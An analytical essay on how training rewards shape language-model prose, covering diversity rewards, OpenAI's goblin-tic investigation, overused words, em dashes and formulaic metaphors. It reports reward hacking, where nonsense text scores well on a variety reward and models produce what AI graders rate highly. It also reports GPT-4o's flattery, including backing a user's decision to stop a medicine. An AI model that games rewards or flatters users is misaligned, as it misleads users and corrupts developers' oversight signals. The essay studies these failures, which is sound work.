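| Opening | Word pairs found in no other opening | Leave-one-out reward |
|---|---|---|
| There was no boat at the quay. | 0 of 6 | 0 |
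| There was no ferry at the quay. | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Marta found no boat at the quay. | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Quay marmalade unboats the Tuesday of Marta. | 6 of 6 | 1 |

The group contains 16 different word pairs out of 24, or 67%. Without the nonsense opening, it would contain 10 out of 18, or 56%. The nonsense opening therefore gets the full reward because it raises the group's variety, while each sensible opening lowers the variety and gets no reward.

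Other terms in the reward have to offset this. The main translation experiments used weights of 0.3 for BLEU (word overlap with a human translation), 0.4 for COMET (a trained model's estimate of translation quality), 0.2 for variety and 0.1 for a length penalty. Suppose a nonsensical translation scores 0.5 lower than a good one on both BLEU and COMET, but scores 1 for variety while the good one scores 0. The nonsensical translation loses 0.35 and gains 0.2, so the good one still gets the higher reward. If variety had a weight of 0.6 and BLEU and COMET had 0.15 each, the nonsensical translation would lose 0.15 and gain 0.6, giving it a much higher reward than the good one.

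Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör tried the second set of weights on English-to-Turkish translation with the Self-BLEU reward, and the BLEU score fell from 9.04 to 3.34. COMET and two quality measures that weren't part of the reward also fell. The extra weight didn't make the vocabulary richer, since two measures of richness went down and the third barely changed. In earlier runs, the policy had raised its variety score by writing much longer translations, which tend to contain more distinct word pairs, so the researchers added the length penalty.

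### Gains and costs in literary translation

The results were much better with the main weights. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on translated books, then trained it with GRPO on 5,000 more sentences. They measured vocabulary diversity by MTLD, which is roughly the average number of words before a text's vocabulary becomes repetitive. Each cell shows MTLD, then BLEU.

| | SFT | GRPO, no variety reward | GRPO, leave-one-out | GRPO, Self-BLEU |
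|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish to English | 96 / 18.7 | 133 / 21.2 | 155 / 19.4 | 145 / 21.1 |
| English to Turkish | 167 / 9.5 | 202 / 10.0 | 1,102 / 7.2 | 1,086 / 9.0 |
| German to English | 92 / 25.7 | 111 / 28.2 | 122 / 26.9 | 127 / 27.6 |
| English to German | 143 / 18.4 | 199 / 19.6 | 198 / 18.1 | 193 / 19.7 |

GRPO without any reward for variety produced much of the gain over SFT. Compared with that version, the leave-one-out reward lowered BLEU by 1.3 to 2.7 points, and the Self-BLEU reward lowered it by at most 0.9. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because BLEU penalises a translator for choosing a different word from the human one, even a better word. COMET scores hardly fell, and for Turkish they rose. The version without a variety reward also gave more weight to the quality measures, which favoured its BLEU score. A fairer comparison, for German to English, used a baseline with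 the same weights but the variety reward fixed at zero. Against that baseline, the Self-BLEU reward raised MTLD from 114 to 127 and lowered BLEU by 0.8.

The fivefold jump in Turkish is probably misleading. In the tests of different weights, one policy had an MTLD of 1,086 and another 182, yet the number of different words divided by the total was almost the same (0.457 and 0.456). By a third measure, the policy with the lower MTLD had a slightly richer vocabulary. A few translations that got stuck repeating a phrase could produce this gap, because each repetition would add another short run to the average. If so, the jump shows that fewer translations got stuck, not that the vocabulary became five times as rich.

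The reward measures how much several translations of one sentence differ from each other, while the test, MTLD, measures the range of words across the trained policy's top-ranked translations, one per sentence. Training on this reward seems to have improved MTLD in three of the four translation directions, but the results don't show how varied the alternative translations became. Each policy was trained only once, and no readers judged the translations.

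Raising the KL penalty coefficient, beta, from 0 to 0.2 nearly halved the Turkish MTLD score, even though the penalty is supposed to preserve variety. A likely reason is that it held the policy close to a starting model with a limited vocabulary. A developer who wants more variety than the starting model has may therefore need a weak penalty and strong quality rewards.

### Different meanings and different plots

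A policy can satisfy a reward for wording by retelling the same story in other words. If Elara vanishes in one opening and disappears in the next, the two may have few word pairs in common but no difference in plot. The diversity reward used as a baseline in *Creative Priming* (2026) tries to measure differences in meaning instead. It turns each response into a list of numbers, as the authorship verifier does, and calculates the distance between them. It then multiplies diversity by quality, which makes it harder for one to compensate for a lack of the other:

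| Opening | Quality | Diversity | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary but competent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Fresh and nearly as good | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Nonsense | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

With these invented scores, the nonsense and the competent opening have the same average, but the nonsense has the lowest product. If the quality scorer gave the nonsense 0.3 instead of 0.1, however, its product would rise to 0.27 and it would rank above the competent opening. Multiplication can't correct for a judge that overrates obscure prose, as OpenAI's models did in Heilig's tests.

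*DPWriter* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, ACL 2026) tries to introduce variety before the policy writes any prose. The policy first plans a text in explicit steps, and the training method makes the plans branch in different directions. Plans and texts then receive a higher reward if they differ from the others in their group. The paper reports significantly more diversity on creative writing benchmarks with no loss of quality.

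Branching plans are a sensible way to get different plots, because a policy has usually settled what happens by the time it chooses between words like "vanished" and "disappeared". They are less obviously useful for varying style, since a policy could plan a robbery, a wedding and a shipwreck and write all three in the same voice.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues pretraining the model on creative writing chosen for its range of styles and narratives before any reinforcement learning. It then rewards diversity while trying to keep the stories complete and faithful to the prompt. The extra pretraining should give the reward more unusual stories to reinforce. If all 16 texts in a group are about a character named Elara, rewarding the one that differs most will probably just produce another story about her with slight differences.

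## What deployed models show

Training experiments usually test one or a few rewards on a model that hardly anyone uses afterward. A commercial model learns from many rewards at once, and its developer may reuse its outputs to train the next model. Millions of people read what it writes and notice habits that no benchmark measures. But they see only the finished model, so they can usually only guess at the cause of a habit unless the company investigates and publishes its findings.

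### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such investigation. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, since no test score had dropped and a single mention of a "little goblin" was harmless.

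The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4 and was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

The Nerdy personality's prompt asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor, which explains some of the whimsy. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

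OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt during training. To use invented rates, if goblins went from appearing in 4% of Nerdy outputs to 12%, they might have gone from 0.05% of other outputs to 0.15%. We would expect equal proportional growth if training had made the word more probable everywhere.

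OpenAI believes that the habit then spread further through SFT. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, and developers reuse some of the model's answers as SFT examples, which teach the model to mention goblins more often. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be tics as well, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

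### Repairs, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often once the personality was retired. This doesn't show that the model itself had changed, because two thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions had come from responses that used the Nerdy prompt.

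GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress such mentions. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who like the creatures.

The Nerdy prompt can't explain GPT-5.5's goblins, so they must come from its training or from some other prompt. But its training had begun before the repairs, so this case doesn't show how much the SFT examples and the reward each contributed.

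Filtering by word also requires someone to notice the word first. OpenAI found "raccoon" and "pigeon" only because "goblin" had already prompted an investigation. A filter can also remove legitimate uses of a word, as it would have for most uses of "frog".

### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI's explanation has four steps, and each rests on a measurement that allows another interpretation.

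| Step in the explanation | What OpenAI measured | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy personality produced most of the goblins | Its share of responses and of mentions | The prompt alone, without any effect of training |
| Its reward favoured creature words | Scores of outputs with and without them | Those outputs were more playful in other ways too |
| The habit spread to other prompts | Growth with and without the Nerdy prompt | Another reward or dataset raised both |
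| SFT strengthened it | Creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data | The examples reflect the habit but added little to it |

The alternative in the second row would make little difference to the result. If the reward favoured playfulness and goblins merely tended to occur in playful answers, training would still have reinforced the goblins, because every token in a high-scoring answer gets the same credit. The alternative would matter for the repair, however, because a reward for playfulness in general could produce a new tic after OpenAI had removed the goblins. The company could test which explanation is right by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same outputs and scoring them again.

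The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the creature outputs scored higher, not a measure of how much higher they scored. It is consistent with 16 of 21 datasets, and if the reward favoured neither kind of output, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 3% of the time. Even a small advantage could have been enough, since optimisation can turn a half-point reward gap into a habit that appears in most texts.

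To confirm the whole explanation, OpenAI would have to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward and count how often it mentions goblins, but it reports no such experiment. Outsiders can't run it because the reward, the training outputs and the usage logs are private. They can count goblin mentions in a public model's answers, but that would confirm only that the habit exists. The account is still fairly credible, since the separate measurements are consistent with each other and the company is blaming its own training.

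### Overused words and the people who rate them

A program can detect a model's verbal tics before users notice them by comparing how often the model uses each word before and after post-training. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, did this for scientific English, where "delve" and "intricate" had become notorious. They had two versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The Base version had no post-training, while the Instruct version had been through SFT and preference training.

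| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (as a verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and all but one of them were also more common in its continuations than in the abstracts' real second halves. So the comparison does identify words that the model overuses by human standards. Its estimates of how much their use increased are less reliable. The paper reports a rise of over 8,000% for "nuanced", but the starting rate was 0.6 uses per million words, which is only one or two uses in a corpus of 2.3 million. The list also includes "radar", because a few of the abstracts were about radar.

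The comparison also can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the rest of post-training. Juzek and Ward consider preferences the most plausible cause because nobody has shown that instruction tuning leads to overused words. But Zhang and colleagues found that most of Tülu 3's loss of variety occurred during SFT, so SFT remains a possible cause. Measuring word frequencies after each stage of Tülu 3's training would help settle this.

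To test the role of preferences more directly, the researchers ran an experiment with people. They had Llama Instruct write hundreds of short abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, and scored each abstract by adding up the percentage increases of its words. They removed abstracts with the most notorious words, such as "delve", which readers might have recognised as signs of AI. They then chose 30 pairs of similar length from the rest, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring abstract. They recruited 400 participants from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South.

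After careless participants were excluded, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% of them were for the abstract with more of the overused words, a gap of about 0.1 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. A policy trained on that gap with beta at 0.1 would multiply the odds of such an abstract by 2.6, a noticeable shift but far smaller than the increases in the table.

Even this small preference is uncertain. The paper reports it as highly significant, using a test that treats all 4,039 choices as independent. It also reports a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. That model gives the same 52.4%, but the paper tests whether this figure differs from zero, when it should test against 50%, which would mean no preference. The reported numbers imply a margin of error of about three points, so the result is consistent with an even split.

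"Nuanced" is a particular problem for the explanation. It had the largest increase of any word, but participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. They had not planned this comparison in advance, but if the result holds up, Llama can't be using "nuanced" so much because raters directly liked the word.

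If raters do prefer such words, their taste may be ahead of everyone else's, since raters tend to be young and most of the words were already becoming more common before language models. Raters may also skim unfamiliar texts and take an impressive word as a sign of quality. The experiment would tend to underestimate that effect, because it excluded people who read too fast.

### Em dashes

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) proposes that language models' habit of using em dashes comes from Markdown, a way of marking headings, lists and bold text with ordinary keyboard symbols. Much of the well-organised text on the web uses Markdown. The em dash isn't a Markdown symbol, but Markdown uses other dashes to separate units of text, and on this theory a model learns to treat dashes in general as boundaries. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops the headings and bullet points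 but keeps the em dash, because it is also normal punctuation. Preference training then strengthens or weakens the habit.

To test this, Freeburg had 12 models write essays on everyday topics with and without an instruction to avoid Markdown, and told four of them in a further condition not to use em dashes at all. These are the numbers of em dashes per 1,000 words for those four:

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
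|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No Markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0 | 0 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23, but individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so what counts as "overuse" depends heavily on which human writers are the baseline.

The results for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek fit the theory. The results for Claude also fit with some extra assumptions, because Freeburg attributes any difference between models to their preference training. Freeburg acknowledges that this makes the theory hard to test, since frequent em dashes can be attributed to training that amplified the habit and their absence to training that suppressed it.

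Across the 12 models, those that used more Markdown also tended to use more em dashes, with a correlation of about 0.57. This is modest support for a causal link, but several of the models come from the same company, and a developer's preference data could encourage both Markdown and em dashes without either causing the other.

In the only comparison of a model before and after post-training, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version used none. This is evidence against the idea that Markdown in the pretraining data makes models use unusually many em dashes. If it did, the base model should use more of them than people do, but it used far fewer than the human average. Freeburg did not vary the amount of Markdown in any model's training data, which a direct test would require.

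Other explanations are still possible. The blogger Sean Goedecke has suggested that models learned the em dash from digitised nineteenth-century books. Raters may also favour it because they associate it with educated writing. Freeburg objects that semicolons sound educated too but don't persist despite instructions as em dashes do, although the study didn't count semicolons. Some of the variation may be deliberate. Freeburg cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying publicly that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes to suit users.

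Language models' habit of using em dashes seems to have spread to text that people publish under their own names. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, counted em dashes in the Discussion sections of 69,632 papers on medRxiv, a site where medical researchers post papers before peer review. The share with at least one em dash was 4.23% before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 11.58% afterwards. The share hardly changed in 2023, doubled to 8% in 2024 and reached 20.3% in 2025.

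Czuma registered the analysis plan in advance and included two checks that could have undermined the result. Czuma found no increase when splitting the earlier papers at an arbitrary date in 2021. In the Acknowledgments, which authors have less reason to polish with a model, the share rose only from 0.22% to 0.46%. These checks make it less likely that a general change in fashion or in the website's software explains the rise. Czuma emphasises that the study can't prove language models caused it. The study also doesn't examine why models use em dashes.

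The timing is also ambiguous, because in 2024 and 2025 more researchers may have started using models and the models themselves may have changed. In Freeburg's main comparison, GPT-4.1 used more than two and a half times as many em dashes as the older GPT-4o.

The rise makes scientific papers from 2025 a less reliable standard for developers checking a policy's outputs for tics, because models have probably already influenced the prose in those papers. Papers from before 2023 are safer to use.

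### Striking images in fiction by DeepSeek R1

It is harder for a program to check whether an image makes sense than to count words or dashes. In the essay *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, the blogger nostalgebraist examined fiction by DeepSeek R1 and by an experimental OpenAI model trained for creative writing. The essay's main criticism is that the stories are crammed with "eyeball kicks", the poet Allen Ginsberg's term for flashy phrases that impress the reader at once.

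In one passage that Alexander reprints, a jar of Sam's laughter has shattered and the sound has "pooled on the floorboards like liquid amber". In the next sentence, the laughter is also a summer, ripe with fireflies and wine, and it is fermenting in the cracks. Each image is pleasant enough alone, but together they turn the laughter into a resin, a season and a fermenting drink without conveying what it sounds like.

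Coagulopath, another writer, noticed that R1 seems to pick from 20 or 30 stock images, such as shadows, echoes and whispers. Other habits include attaching an abstract noun to a physical object and writing sentences of the form "not this but that". Asking for a new version of a story mostly produces the same habits in a different order.

Alexander defends some of the images. He points out that one story's description of its own emotions as "dyed and draped over sentences" makes sense, and is irritating only because something similar turns up every few sentences. In reward design, a judge could penalise a senseless metaphor whenever one appears, but overuse of good metaphors is a fault of the whole story, or of many stories together.

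Alexander argues that the models learned superficial tricks because people with little training rated their writing and liked such tricks. He compares this to the schooling described in an essay by a Kenyan writer who had been accused of sounding like ChatGPT. The writer's school examiners gave high marks for opening with a proverb and using an impressive vocabulary, so pupils memorised lists of "wow words". The comparison is apt because exam marks are also a reward, and pupils learn whatever earns them.

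But Alexander says only that this kind of training is likely, and the stories can't confirm it. Human raters could have caused the style, and so could an AI judge, since OpenAI's models rated far-fetched nonsense above plain sentences in Heilig's tests. The models could also have picked it up from poetry or other models' outputs in their training data. The similarity between two companies' models suggests a common influence, but any of these could be common to both.

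Close reading also can't show how common a fault is, since critics tend to quote the most striking passages. To estimate the frequency, readers would have to mark the images in a random sample of stories. The essay does show that training did not remove these images from the models' fiction, whether or not it introduced them. It also gives developers real examples for testing whether a reward model scores such images higher.

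### Flattery and users' ratings

Ratings from users can change a model's manner as well as its wording. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. Users posted examples of it praising whatever they wrote, and one said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI said it had given a lot of weight to immediate reactions, such as a thumbs-up, and that the model had drifted towards insincere support.

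A thumbs-up records how someone feels on first reading an answer. A user can give one for a compliment even if the advice turns out to be bad, and even if they would tire of compliments within a week. As with the goblins, the explanation comes from the company that trained the model. The rollback removed everything in the update, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. In the company's tests on health questions, the average answer became 12% shorter. The updated model also made more factual errors than the previous version on all six of OpenAI's measures, and its score on the harder health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. These results are a reason to retest a model's accuracy after adjusting its manner, although other changes in the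 same update may have caused the errors. Infobae adds that OpenAI's release note gave no comparative results for flattery.

### Statements about prose in late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released two more models. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it promises professional outputs that match industry standards. Rakt (2026) reports in *Le nouveau ChatGPT vient de sortir, il promet des textes plus humains* that one of the models writes more natural text that doesn't seem to come from an AI.

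A blind comparison could test that claim, but prose can seem human without being well written. A developer can make a model's prose harder to recognise by removing the tics that people have learned to look for. In Freeburg's main comparison, GPT-5.4 used 87% fewer em dashes than GPT-4.1, but we can't tell from that whether readers enjoyed its essays more.

Altman was more cautious about the new models' manner. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he said that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritise this in upcoming releases. He meant the general experience of using the models, which includes more than their prose. The post concludes that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, and that this often isn't what the user wanted. This is one blogger's impression and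 not a measurement of any reward, but it describes the same failure that experimenters have deliberately produced in much smaller models.
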